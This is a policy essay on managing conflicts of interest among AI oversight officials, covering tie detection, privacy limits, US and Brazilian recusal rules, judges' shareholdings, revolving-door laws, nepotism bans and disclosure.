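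When ties are undeclared, records of people's work can sometimes serve as a substitute. Abramo and colleagues counted how many years each candidate had spent at the same university, and in the same field, as the president of the promotion committee. They estimated that a candidate with average research output and five such years had a 27.6 percent chance of promotion, compared with 23.1 percent for a candidate with the best research output and no such years. The effect of having a possible relative on the faculty was not statistically significant. These results suggest that a search for relatives can miss the relationships that matter most, though they do not prove favouritism, because the president may have known the local candidates' abilities better.

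AI researchers' papers and career histories are often public, so an oversight body could easily find out who has worked with whom. But the field is so small that this search would flag a large share of the experts, and it could not distinguish a close friend from a co-author whom the overseer has disliked for years. There is still no good way to detect friendships and romances other than asking people and giving them a reason to answer honestly.

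### Privacy limits

The law restricts both what an oversight body can ask and what it can do with the answers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a legal basis for using personal data and to collect no more than they need. It gives extra protection to information about people's sex lives and sexual orientation, and to biometric data that identifies them. In 2022, in a case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. The partner also has rights, and has usually not agreed to any check.

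In May 2025, Romania's Constitutional Court decided the case of a civil servant who had been fined for leaving her husband's income out of her financial declaration, according to *Romania / Constitutional Court / no. 297*, a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). Verfassungsblog (2025) reported that the court ruled against both publishing declarations online and requiring officials to declare the wealth of adult relatives. Lupășteanu (2025) writes in *CCR* that one of the court's reasons was that officials had to take responsibility for information about their spouses that they did not have.

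Critics thought the ruling would make corruption much easier to hide. Romania Insider's *Transparency International warns of setback of integrity standards in Romania* (2025) reported the campaign group's fear that officials would move assets into relatives' names. Horia Georgescu, a former president of ANI, said in Spotmedia's *Former president of ANI, on the CCR decision* that the agency could no longer usefully compare income with spending. These objections are strong for investigations of hidden wealth, but finding a personal tie takes much less information. An AI oversight body needs to know who an evaluator's husband is and where he works, and only an ethics officer has to see the answer. PREVENT's checks, which do not depend on publication, continued after the ruling and led to three warnings in the last quarter of 2025.

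A further ruling in August 2026 bears on romances. The Romanian court decided that lawmakers could not impose duties on people because of personal relationships that the state does not legally recognise, and found the category too vague, anticor.world (2026) reported. A private evaluator or company board might still require people to declare such relationships as a condition of appointment, but it would have to define which relationships it meant and comply with data-protection law.

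Language models could reduce the work involved in many of these searches. A model can read wedding notices, obituaries and the acknowledgements in old dissertations, none of which appear in a government register. It can also confuse two people with the same name, and one such mistake in every 10,000 pairs would again produce 120 false flags. Easier searching also means that published declarations reveal more. Marinescu (2025), in *CCR refuses digital transparency*, accused Romania's Constitutional Court of using AI as a pretext for keeping declarations off the internet.

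ANI has built an AI tool for internal work that runs offline on its own computers. An AI oversight body that used a model to search for ties would have an additional reason to run it this way, because using a developer's online service would mean sending a list of its staff's relatives and friends to one of the companies it oversees.

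## Whether recusal protects decisions

A recusal rule can fail because it does not cover an official's family or personal tie, because the official ignores it, or because she stands aside but still influences the decision. There is good evidence that some US judges have ignored a clear recusal rule, but very little evidence on whether standing aside changes decisions.

### Which ties the US rules cover

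Three US rules define whose interests count, and they bind federal officials and judges, not company boards or private evaluators. One of them, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (18 U.S.C. § 208, 2009), is a criminal law for executive branch employees. It forbids an employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract, investigation or other particular matter in which she knows that she, her spouse or her minor child has a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if a colleague signs the decision. The law does not count the interests of an adult child or an unmarried partner as the employee's own.

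A regulation from the Office of Government Ethics, *Personal and business relationships* (2025), closes some of these gaps for matters that involve specific parties, such as one company's licence. If the matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in an employee's household, or if someone with whom she has a covered relationship is a party or represents one, she must consider whether "a reasonable person with knowledge of the relevant facts" would question her impartiality. Covered relationships include those with household members, relatives she is close to, and any organisation that employs her spouse, parent or child.

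That list leaves out siblings' employers. If an official's brother trains models for an AI developer, she may have a covered relationship with him, but not with the developer. A live-in boyfriend is a member of her household, so she must consider any shares he owns, but his employer is not on the list either. An adult daughter who lives elsewhere could hold a large stake in the developer without triggering the test. The Office of Government Ethics' *Employee's Obligation under 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502(a)* (1994) explained that only a household member's financial interest does so.

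The rule for judges, section 455 of Title 28 of the United States Code, covers more of the family. A judge must stand aside if she, her husband or a minor child living with them has a financial interest in a party, "however small". She must also stand aside if a relative of hers or her husband's is a party, a lawyer in the case or a director of a party, or has an interest that the outcome could substantially affect. This applies to relatives up to the third degree, which includes nephews and aunts but not first cousins. She must also stand aside whenever her impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

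The table applies the three rules to an official or judge with a tie to the company whose case she is handling.

| Tie | Section 208 | Ethics regulation | Section 455 (judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her husband owns shares | Must stand aside without a waiver or exemption | Section 208 takes priority | Must stand aside |
| Her adult daughter is a junior employee | No imputation | Reasonable-person test | Must stand aside if the outcome could substantially affect the daughter; otherwise the general test |
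| Her brother is a junior employee | No imputation | Not on the list | Same as for the daughter |
| Her live-in boyfriend owns shares | No imputation | Reasonable-person test | General test |
| Her best friend runs the company | No imputation | Not on the list | General test |

Friends are on none of the lists, but under the ethics regulation, employees who worry about an unlisted tie should apply the same test to it. In one of the regulation's examples, a Defense Department employee who leads the testing of a jet engine could reasonably decide to stand aside because a lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. In another, an employee who tests a contractor's aircraft electronics has an adult child in the contractor's human resources department, but could reasonably stay because the child's work has nothing to do with the electronics. This is a sensible way to rank ties, but the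 friendship counts only if the employee worries about it. The clause that makes recusal compulsory applies only to household finances and covered relationships. A supervisor who hears of the friendship can still give the work to someone else, according to a note in the Office of Government Ethics rules.

The regulation also does not cover general policy. A Labor Department employee may help draft safety legislation that will cost her husband's employer money, because the legislation affects all employers with five or more workers. That reasoning is weaker for AI, where a rule for all developers of the most advanced models might affect only a handful of companies.

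### Who decides, and who can grant a waiver

Under the ethics regulation, an employee usually decides first whether her tie is a problem, but a designated agency official can overrule her at any time. Judges have less supervision at this first step, since section 455 requires each judge to disqualify herself. Both arrangements are risky if bias is unconscious, as it may have been among the SEC's reviewers. The regulation does make an employee's reputation for honesty irrelevant, which guards against the common mistake of excusing a tie because the person is trusted. Brockman gave trust as his reason for keeping Zilis on OpenAI's board.

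An employee can get a waiver from section 208 if she discloses the interest in advance and the official responsible for her appointment finds in writing that it is too small to be likely to affect her work. The terms are easier for experts on federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of either kind of waiver.

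Permission under the ethics regulation leaves less of a written record. The agency can let an employee take part if its need for her outweighs the doubts a reasonable person would have. It can consider how close the relationship is, how much discretion she has and how hard it would be to reassign the work. For example, a tax auditor whose child joins the company under audit might be allowed to finish if the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows it as well and other people will review it. The agency need not put this permission in writing unless the employee asks, so outsiders may never learn how often it is granted. In a small AI agency, where few people can test an advanced model, replacements could be so hard to find that the agency could justify permission in almost every case.

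Judges have less room for exceptions. The parties cannot waive any of the specific grounds in section 455, so a company never has to accept a judge who owns shares in its rival to avoid offending her. They can waive only the general ground, and only after the judge has explained the problem on the record.

### Judges who heard cases despite a conflict

The best evidence on compliance with recusal rules concerns judges' shareholdings. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal compared the financial disclosure forms of about 700 federal judges with court records. It found that from 2010 to 2018, 131 judges heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned shares (ABA Journal, *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*).

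Many of the judges said they had made mistakes. Some had misspelled company names on the lists that their conflict-checking software used, and others wrongly thought that shares in an account run by a money manager didn't count. Judge Julia Smith Gibbons wrote an opinion in favour of Ford after her husband's financial adviser bought Ford shares for his retirement account. She said she had misunderstood the rule on a husband's holdings. Judge Rodney Gilstrap accounted for 138 of the cases, a fifth of the total. He told the newspaper he had not thought he needed to recuse himself when a case required little or no action from him, or when a trust for his wife held the shares.

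U.S. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in his *2021 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He accepted that the judges had broken an ethics rule, but calculated a compliance rate of 99.97 percent based on the 2.5 million civil cases federal courts had received in that period. He added that 83 of the 131 judges had only one or two lapses, which were probably oversights. The watchdog group CREW pointed out in *Justice Roberts gets it wrong* that 61 judges had traded shares in a party while its case was pending.

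Roberts's percentage is misleading because most of the 2.5 million cases probably did not involve a company whose shares the judge owned, so the judge could not have broken the rule. A fair rate would compare the 685 breaches with the number of times judges with a financial interest stood aside. If they did so in 2,055 cases, for instance, the compliance rate would be 75 percent. The Journal's rate, which counts judges instead of cases, is more informative. Slashdot's *131 Federal Judges Broke the Law by Hearing Cases* quotes the Journal's finding that about two-thirds of district judges disclosed individual shares, and that nearly one in five of those judges heard at least one case they should not have.

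The Journal also reported that about two-thirds of the 131 judges ruled in favour of their financial interests on contested motions. This could reflect bias, but large companies may also win most such motions before any judge. Roberts correctly noted that the Journal had not reported that any conflict affected a judge's decision, but the newspaper had counted breaches and did not compare the rulings with those of judges who owned no shares.

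The findings led 56 judges to say they would notify the parties in 329 lawsuits, some of which might then go to new judges. They also led to a law in May 2022 that required judges to report share trades of more than $1,000 within 45 days and courts to put disclosure forms online, according to ABA Journal's *New law toughens stock disclosure requirements for federal judges*. The law did not stop judges from owning shares, and a year later they were still buying nearly as much stock as they sold, according to Fix the Court's *Federal Judges Are Buying Nearly As Much Stock As They're Selling* (2023).

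The Supreme Court announced its own conflict-checking software in February 2026. A month earlier, Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn from a case days before the hearing because he owned shares in an oil company, Guillén (2026) reported in *Supreme Court steps up recusal checks after Alito near-miss*. Lower-court judges have used such software since 2007, according to Fix the Court's *Positive steps the justices have taken on ethics* (2026), so they had it throughout the period when the Journal found 685 breaches. SCOTUSblog explained that the Supreme Court's system compares the parties and lawyers in a case with a list from each justice's office. It cannot flag a company that a justice leaves off the list. If judges overlook shares that appear on their own disclosure forms, AI evaluators are likely to overlook some of their relatives' jobs.

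### Brazil's rule on relatives' law firms

Brazil adopted a wider rule in 2015. It barred a judge from any case in which a party was a client of a law firm belonging to the judge's spouse, partner or relative up to the third degree. The bar applied even if a different firm represented that party in court. Justice Gilmar Mendes (2023) quoted the rule in *Voto-Vista*, his opinion in a Supreme Court case in which the national association of judges challenged the rule.

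The association argued that judges could not know all their relatives' clients and might be punished for a conflict they didn't know about. According to Justice Edson Fachin's opinion, the Senate replied that no judge could be punished without knowing about the client. Mendes disagreed with Fachin, and the court struck down the rule in August 2023, as a bulletin from Brazil's Federal Justice Council reported (CJF, 2023).

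The US rules deal with this problem by covering many ties only if the official knows about them. That is fairer, but it gives officials a reason to avoid learning about their ties. Section 455 therefore also directs judges to make a reasonable effort to learn about the finances of their spouses and the minor children who live with them.

Five months after the Brazilian ruling, Banco Master signed a contract with the law firm of Viviane Barci de Moraes, the wife of Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes. A police report valued the contract at 108 million reais over three years, according to MercoPress' *A Brazilian Supreme Court justice lifts secrecy on a banker's messages* (2026). The Brazilian Report cited an earlier newspaper figure of 129 million reais, or about $25 million. Tax documents showed that the firm received about 80 million reais, according to Azedo's *Novas revelações constrangem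 Moraes ainda mais no julgamento do Master* (2026). The central bank closed Master in November 2025 over suspected fraud, and police arrested its owner, Daniel Vorcaro.

*Moraes e Vorcaro* (Lages, 2026) reports that Moraes voted in a judgment that favoured the bank's interests four months after the contract. In September 2026 he was also in charge of another case in which Master had an interest. The court had assigned it to him because he was its vice-president, and he had not yet made a decision, according to *Moraes é relator no STF de processo que tem Master como interessado* (Gullino, 2026). He might have voted the same way in the earlier case without the contract, so the timing does not prove a favour. But the 2015 rule would have kept him out of any case in which Master was a party while it was his wife's client, though it might not have covered a case that only affected the bank.

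The association's argument about unknown clients would not have applied here, because the couple said that Moraes had access to the contract. They denied a police finding that suggested he had edited the draft. *Moraes defende contrato de R$ 130 milhões do Master com escritório* (Bonin, 2026) reported that he defended the arrangement by saying his wife and two children were lawyers with the same right to practise as anyone else. That is a good reason for the firm to be free to take the client, but it does not explain why he should hear the client's cases. The firm said its work included helping Master to earn a government ethics seal, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

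Moraes had not been charged when MercoPress reported on the case in September. In November, Diario de Pernambuco's *PF conclui relatórios sobre ligação de Moraes, Nunes Marques e Toffoli* (2026) relayed a columnist's account that the police material on Moraes and two other justices did not point to a crime. Later that month, police submitted reports to the court on ten justices whose names appeared in the bank's data, and four of those reports went to the prosecutor-general, according to The Rio Times' *4 Brazil Justices' Files Go to Prosecutor* (2026). The damage to the court did not depend on proof of a crime. Bloomberg Law's *Bank Fraud Case Casts a Shadow Over Brazil's Powerful Top Court* (2026) had already described in January what might become the court's worst credibility crisis since the return of democracy.

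### Influence without a vote

One allegation against Moraes concerns private conversations, which a rule about court cases would not cover. The newspaper O Globo reported that he had spoken to the central bank's president in favour of letting a public bank buy Master. Moraes said they had met only to discuss US sanctions against him, according to Agência Brasil (2025).

A recused member of an AI safety board would have similar opportunities. If she chairs the board, she may already have decided when it will discuss the model and for how long. Her staff may write the recommendation, knowing her views and that she decides their promotions. She may also tell a colleague over lunch that the developer's explanation seemed convincing. Section 208 forbids giving advice, but conversations like this are not recorded.

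The US ethics regulation does little to prevent this. An employee must make sure she does not take part, but she usually need not file a written statement, so colleagues may not know to keep the papers from her. A safety board could require written notice to everyone working on the case, put another member in charge of the agenda and staff, and block her access to the files. These steps would not stop private talk, but colleagues who had read the notice would at least know it was improper.

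### When two of five members stand aside

Suppose an AI developer's safety board has five members, needs three for a quorum and decides by a majority of those voting. Two members are married to employees of the developer and recuse themselves from a decision on releasing a model. If recused members do not count towards the quorum, the board can decide only if all three remaining members attend, and two votes are then enough to settle the matter.

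Recusal can leave a board without a quorum. Suppose a five-member board needs three members for a quorum, and each member independently misses one meeting in ten. With all five eligible, the board falls short less than 1 percent of the time. If two are recused and don't count towards the quorum, all three remaining members must attend, and the board falls short 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). The board could count recused members towards the quorum, but then it could meet with two recused members and one other, who would decide the matter alone.

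When recusals stall a board, who benefits depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If the developer needs approval to release a model, it has to wait, and the board will be under pressure to grant its conflicted members a waiver. If the developer can release the model unless the board objects, the release can go ahead, and the developer could even remove a critic from the decision by hiring her husband.

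Recusals can leave even a larger body without a quorum. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices have recused themselves from petitions involving Penguin Random House, which published their books, according to Fix the Court. If all four did so in one case, only five justices would remain, and the court needs six.

Alternates are the most direct remedy for a small board. The board should appoint them and check their ties in advance, then use them in a fixed or random order so that nobody can pick a lenient one. It would also need more alternates than it might expect. If 40 percent of qualified people have a tie to a given developer, a pool of three alternates has about a 65 percent chance of including at least two people with no tie. With five alternates, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Both figures assume that the ties are independent, but experts who know one another may well share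 them.

A larger agency can reassign the case. Brazil's Supreme Court moved the Master investigation from Justice Dias Toffoli to Justice André Mendonça after critics objected that Toffoli had limited the police's access to evidence. Mendonça restored that access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Brazil court faces new scandal*. Changing the judge visibly affected the investigation, although two judges may disagree about evidence for reasons unrelated to personal ties.

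Reassigning a recused member's work wastes what that member knows. A safety board could still draw on this knowledge through written questions and answers that every member can read, which would make it harder for the recused member to argue the developer's case unnoticed. A US official covered by section 208 would probably need a waiver even to answer such questions, because giving advice counts as taking part.

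### Evidence that would show whether recusal works

Recusal can improve decisions only if conflicted people would have decided differently, which researchers could test using the Journal's list of cases. Roberts wrote that the federal courts' policymaking body has long supported assigning cases at random. Where courts did so, researchers could compare the 685 cases with similar ones that went to judges who owned no shares in the parties. If companies won contested motions equally often in both groups, shareholdings probably made little difference. The 329 lawsuits in which judges promised to notify the parties might provide a second test if new judges reconsidered enough of the old rulings.

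Brazil's 2023 ruling allows a test that bears more directly on personal ties. Researchers could use difference-in-differences to see whether clients of judges' relatives began to win more often, relative to other litigants, once those judges could hear their cases. They would need the client lists of the relatives' firms, but these are confidential, and even the judges said they could not get them.

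To find out whether a recused member still has influence, a board can compare the decisions a developer gets while she is a member with those it gets after she leaves. If the earlier decisions are milder, her recusal may not have been enough. An AI safety board would have too few cases to learn much from this in a single year. But it could ask each recused member to write down how she would have voted and seal the answer until the case is over. After a few years, the board could read the answers and count the decisions that the recused members' votes would have changed.

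## Whether cooling-off periods and bans on hiring relatives work

Recusal deals with existing conflicts of interest, but governments also try to prevent them. Some rules limit the jobs officials can take, or the people they can lobby, after leaving office. Others bar new officials from handling matters that involve their former employers for a year or two. A few restrict the jobs or lobbying of officials' relatives.

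Most of the evidence concerns officials' own next jobs, and ordinary cooling-off rules do not cover relatives. A developer that has to wait a year before it can make full use of a former regulator could hire her husband while she is still in office. The usual reason for a time limit is that connections generally lose value over time, as the economist Silvia Vannutelli explained in *From Politician to Lobbyist*, published by Northwestern's Institute for Policy Research, but this reasoning does not apply well to marriage.

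### Former officials at AI companies

The main US cooling-off rule, section 207 of Title 18, bars senior federal employees from lobbying their former agency for one year, but it does not stop them from taking a job. According to Public Citizen's *Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland Lead the Way*, a former official can join a lobbying firm immediately and direct its campaign, as long as somebody else contacts her old colleagues.

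AI companies have hired many former officials under these rules. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll as a senior counsellor on national security, two months after he left his post as US Army secretary (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). As secretary, he pushed the Pentagon to use commercial software, a policy that could benefit OpenAI, though nothing suggests that this was his reason. In June, OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of President Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). By October, OpenAI had recruited at least three former Trump officials that year and Anthropic at least two, one of them as a director (Eastmoney, 2026, *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战*).

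Most of these people had made policy or bought technology and had not overseen AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly's earlier job was closer to oversight. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), which had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* named her among Anthropic's hires from the Biden White House. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that later hired them, so her move to Anthropic is a reasonable cause for concern, but there is no evidence that she favoured the company.

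A stricter rule could also hurt officials who never planned to leave government. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks these moves, acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some career officials who had meant to stay. A long ban on industry jobs would then penalise them for being forced out.

### Whether limits on the next job change decisions

The most direct test of revolving-door laws on regulators is a study of the US state commissions that set electricity prices. States adopted these laws in different years, so *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) applies difference-in-differences to prices from 1960 to 1996. If commissioners had been favoring utilities in the hope of a job, prices should have fallen once a law made such jobs harder to get.

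Averaged over all the years after adoption, the laws had no significant effect on prices. Industrial customers paid 5 to 9 percent less in each of the first four years, but the effect then disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers did not change significantly. The laws may not explain all of the temporary drop, because industrial prices were already an estimated 4 percent or so below their earlier level in the year before adoption, although that difference was not statistically significant. Law and Long suggest that regulators eventually had to let utilities recover rising costs, or that utilities found other ways to influence them, such as campaign contributions. Hiring regulators' relatives would be another way, but the study did not look for it.

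Better evidence that these rules change officials' decisions comes from the market for local government bonds. An investment bank usually buys the whole bond and resells it to investors, and it often helps design the bond. The bank earns more from later trading if the terms are complicated. *Search Frictions and Product Design in the Municipal Bond Market* (Brancaccio and Kang, 2025) found that state revolving-door rules reduced the use of nonstandard terms by 6 percent on average. This drop would be expected if officials had been giving way to banks that might later hire them. Whether the public gained is less clear, because nonstandard terms can make a debt easier to repay, and they reduced the risk of default.

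Officials can also avoid a rule by limiting their pay. Section 207's one-year ban applies only to federal employees whose basic pay reaches a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found in payroll records from 2004 to 2021 that unusually many employees in 35 agencies earned just below the threshold. They estimated that about 31 percent of staff in those agencies were holding down their pay to escape the ban, at an average cost of $11,000. Some turned down promotions to do so. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only afterwards, so coincidence is unlikely.

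The same thing happened in the US Congress. A 2007 law, passed after a lobbying scandal, strengthened a one-year ban on lobbying by former staff who had earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary. An early study by Cain and Drutman found that these staff became less likely to move into lobbying than colleagues who earned slightly less. But Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* showed that staff had begun to keep their salaries below the cut-off. One told an employer, "Don't give me this particular pay increase." Dropping below the cut-off raised a staff member's chance of becoming a lobbyist by about two percentage points, when only 1.5 percent of staff became lobbyists in an average year. Cain and Drutman's comparison therefore exaggerates the law's effect, because some of the people most interested in lobbying had moved into the unrestricted group.

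An AI agency could avoid this problem by basing its rule on the work an official has done. The rule would cover anyone who had tested a developer's models or seen its confidential files, whatever their salary or title.

### Longer bans and closer monitoring

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model to predict the effects of other rules. In it, an official can be lenient to improve her prospects in industry but risks being caught. The model predicts that extending the ban from one year to two would reduce leniency by only 0.11 percent, and that abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.3 percent. Doubling the expected cost of being caught would reduce leniency by 50.3 percent, but would also reduce the number of people willing to work for the government by 3 percent.

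These numbers are much less reliable than the payroll evidence. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), put the effect of doubling the restrictions at 2 percent, about 18 times as much. The result for monitoring also follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In simplified form, the official chooses an amount of leniency, *l*, to maximise

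*bl* − ½*γl*²

where *b* is what each unit of leniency adds to her future earnings and *γ* reflects how costly it is for her to be lenient. Her best choice is *l* = *b*/*γ*, so doubling *γ* halves her leniency whatever values the researchers take from the payroll data. The model does illustrate a sound point, which is that an official can stay below a salary threshold but cannot so easily escape a colleague who checks her work.

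The United Kingdom's recent reform was partly meant to improve enforcement. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised former ministers and senior civil servants on jobs they wanted to take, but it could not block a job or fine anyone who ignored its advice. One of its last cases involved former prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government had founded the UK's AI Safety Institute. The committee advised that he could work for Anthropic if he did not lobby the British government on the company's behalf for two years after leaving office.

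The government then abolished the committee. It gave former ministers' cases to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards and civil servants' cases to the Civil Service Commission. It also said it would ask ministers who broke the rules to repay their severance. That is a weak deterrent, because severance is only a quarter of a minister's annual salary and an AI company could easily make up the loss. The reform is too recent to evaluate, and like the old system it covers only officials' own jobs.

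### The effect on recruitment

Limits on the jobs officials can take after leaving can make public office less attractive. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared US states that adopted such laws with states that adopted them later or never. The laws reduced the share of former state legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving from 6.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. They also reduced the average number of new candidates from 0.92 to 0.78, with the steepest decline among moderates and independents. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again, and more of them ran unopposed.

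The fall in registrations may overstate the fall in lobbying. Some former legislators call themselves consultants during the waiting period and do not register, according to Strickland's account for the Public Affairs Council. *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (Strickland 2020) found that longer cooling-off periods had little or no effect on how many legislators became lobbyists.

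Regulators do not face elections, so Law and Long's evidence on utility commissioners is a closer guide for an AI agency. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011) found that commissioners had less expertise in states with revolving-door laws. Their later paper examined 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred from working on their old cases served about three years less than the others and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job.

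Commissioners left sooner under these laws, while legislators stayed longer. The design of the rules may explain the difference. If a rule bars people from working on cases they once handled, every extra year in office adds to the cases they must avoid. But the sample of commissioners is small, and states that chose this type of rule may have differed in other ways.

Weaker recruitment would probably hurt AI agencies more than it would hurt utility commissions, because AI developers can offer the agencies' technical staff far higher pay. Most engineers would give up little under a ban on lobbying former colleagues, since few of them want to lobby, but a ban on working for any developer would rule out most of the jobs they are trained for.

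### How long to keep new officials away from a former employer

US ethics rules generally treat a former employer as a covered relationship for one year. Compliance Week's *Legislation seeks curbs on regulatory revolving door* describes a bill that would have made senior financial regulators recuse themselves from matters that substantially benefited anyone they had worked for in the two years before joining their agency.

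The study of SEC reviewers supports a longer period, because their bias was strongest in their first three to five years and a two-year limit would end before it weakened. Toynbee, who co-wrote the study, wrote for the McCombs School of Business that such loyalties may last longer and extend further than existing restrictions account for. The rules mostly cover direct dealings with a former employer, not with its clients.

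Five years is therefore a reasonable starting point for an AI regulator, although it rests on one study of accountants. It would leave a small agency short of testers. Suppose an agency has 12 testers and has hired one from the same developer in each of the past five years. A one-year limit would keep one of them from testing that developer's models, while a five-year limit would exclude all five. To retain some of their expertise, the agency could let them answer colleagues' technical questions after the first year, but not lead an assessment or approve its findings until the end of the fifth.

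If an official's husband works for an AI developer, a cooling-off period could start only when he leaves that job. Nobody has measured how long the official's sympathy for the husband's former employer would last.

### Rules on relatives' lobbying and jobs

The US Congress restricted lobbying by its members' families in 2007. A senator's spouse who is a registered lobbyist may not lobby any Senate office, unless the spouse was already registered at least a year before the senator's most recent election or before the marriage. Other close relatives may not lobby the senator's own staff. The House of Representatives has a narrower rule that requires members to bar their staff from lobbying contacts with the member's spouse.

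These rules are fairer than a complete ban because they protect a career that began before the marriage or the election. But they apply only to lobbying, so a company can still make a senator's wife its president, as Meta did.

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which JPMorgan broke, restricts hiring based on the employer's purpose. The bank BNY Mellon paid $14.8 million in 2015 over internships for relatives of officials at a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund. An AI developer could face the same charge if it hired a French regulator's son to influence her. The law does not restrict hires made without such intent, even if they create a conflict of interest.

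### Italy's ban on relatives in university departments

Italy adopted a much stricter rule for its universities in 2010. Nobody may compete for a senior professorship, research funding or a contract in a department if a professor there is a relative up to the fourth degree, which includes first cousins. The ban also covers relatives of the university's rector, director-general and board members. It does not cover spouses, an omission that Italy's Constitutional Court upheld in 2019.

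Abramo, D'Angelo and Rosati (2014), in *Relatives in the same university faculty*, asked whether academics with relatives at their university were worse researchers. They identified 493 scientists who were hired or promoted between 2001 and 2003 and shared an uncommon surname with a full professor at the same university. They measured these scientists' productivity from 2004 to 2008 by how often other researchers cited their papers, adjusting for field and number of co-authors.

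On average, these possible relatives ranked at about the 56th percentile among academics of the same rank and field, while others with the same seniority ranked at about the 54th. The difference was not statistically significant. Among those who won promotion, 7.8 percent of the possible relatives were in the bottom fifth for productivity, compared with 10.6 percent of the others. Abramo and colleagues concluded that the ban had "absolutely no empirical grounds for legitimacy".

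That conclusion is too strong. Surname matching probably counted some unrelated people as relatives, which would hide part of any difference between relatives and others. The study acknowledges that a professor can make a relative more productive by offering research money or a place on a good team. It also has no information on rejected candidates, who may have been better than the relatives who got the jobs. Its data predate the ban, so it cannot show whether the ban improved hiring.

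The findings weaken one argument for such bans, that relatives are usually incompetent. But the main concern in AI oversight is impartiality, and an engineer's talent does not make his wife any more impartial when she tests his employer's models.

### Who should bear the cost

A ban on hiring relatives restricts people who hold no public office and may have done nothing wrong. An engineer could lose a top job because his sister joined a regulator, and one of them would have to give up a career to resolve the conflict. He might not find comparable work elsewhere because the field has only a few leading developers.

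The ban might also conflict with employment law. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, is one of many US states that forbid employers to discriminate by marital status. Courts have disagreed about whether such laws cover discrimination based on whom someone is married to. New York's highest court ruled in 1980 that its state's law did not, in a case where Pizza Hut had dismissed a woman because she worked under her husband. A developer that refused to hire regulators' spouses would face some legal risk unless a statute required the refusal.

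Similar rules have damaged women's careers. Abramo and colleagues cite 1966 research showing that anti-nepotism rules at American universities held back women academics. The physicist Maria Goeppert Mayer, who later won a Nobel Prize, worked for years without a regular salary at universities that employed her husband. A modern rule would apply equally to men and women, but couples who have to give up one job will often keep the better-paid one, which is still more often the man's.

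These objections are much weaker if the rule restricts the official's duties and leaves her relative's job alone. The table compares four designs.

| Rule | Who bears most of the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may not hire an official's close relatives while she is in office | The relative | Relatives who already work there |
| The developer may not hire them while she has its case open | The relative, for a limited time | Existing jobs and promises of later ones |
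| Relatives may not lobby her agency | Relatives who lobby | All other jobs |
| She gives up the developer's cases when a relative applies or works there | The official and her agency | Informal influence on her colleagues |

The ban on hiring during an open case targets the moment when a job offer is most suspicious, and it spares people who joined the developer years earlier. It would need a waiting period afterwards, or the developer could delay the offer until the case closed. But the waiting period might make the ban almost permanent. If an agency tests one of a developer's models every three months, spends a month on each test and adds a three-month waiting period, the next test always begins before the ban expires.

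The developer would also need a list of the official's relatives, which would be useful to a company that wanted to influence her. It would be safer for the official to tell an ethics officer when a close relative applies for a job at the developer. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that US law already makes officials stand aside while they negotiate jobs for themselves. An AI oversight body could extend that rule to job applications by spouses, children and siblings. The official would hand over the developer's cases before the relative's first interview, and the relative could then take the job.

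## Whether disclosure changes behaviour

An official can disclose a tie confidentially, for example by telling an ethics officer that her brother has applied for a job at an AI developer. This helps mainly by letting a manager change who does the work. If her agency also discloses the tie on its website, journalists, rival developers and anyone who reads her findings can see it, but public disclosure relies on these outsiders to react.

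### Confidential and public declarations

A confidential declaration is useful only if somebody acts on it. If a tester declares a tie to a developer, the ethics officer can give that developer's model to another tester before work begins. She can also ask about things that nobody should have to publish, such as a new romance, and people have less reason to hide a tie from one discreet colleague than from the public. But if she files the form and does nothing, nobody outside the organisation will know. She may also hesitate to challenge a declaration from the head of the organisation.

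When an official publicly declares a tie, outsiders can check whether the declaration is complete and ask what the oversight body did about the tie. Having to declare ties may also discourage people from taking on a conflict they would be embarrassed to announce. Readers can treat the official's findings with more caution, although they cannot tell from the declaration how much more is warranted.

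*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) compared disclosure rules in 175 countries. Countries where the public could see politicians' declarations tended to have less corruption, but disclosure only to parliament was not linked to lower corruption. This is weak evidence that publication reduces corruption, because richer and more democratic countries with a free press also publish more. It is even weaker evidence against disclosure to ethics officers, because a parliament that keeps its own members' forms is supervising itself.

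### Holden Karnofsky, OpenAI and Anthropic

Shivon Zilis's fellow directors at OpenAI learned who her children's father was because a news site was about to reveal it. The personal ties of Holden Karnofsky, an earlier member of the same board, were already listed on a public web page when he joined.

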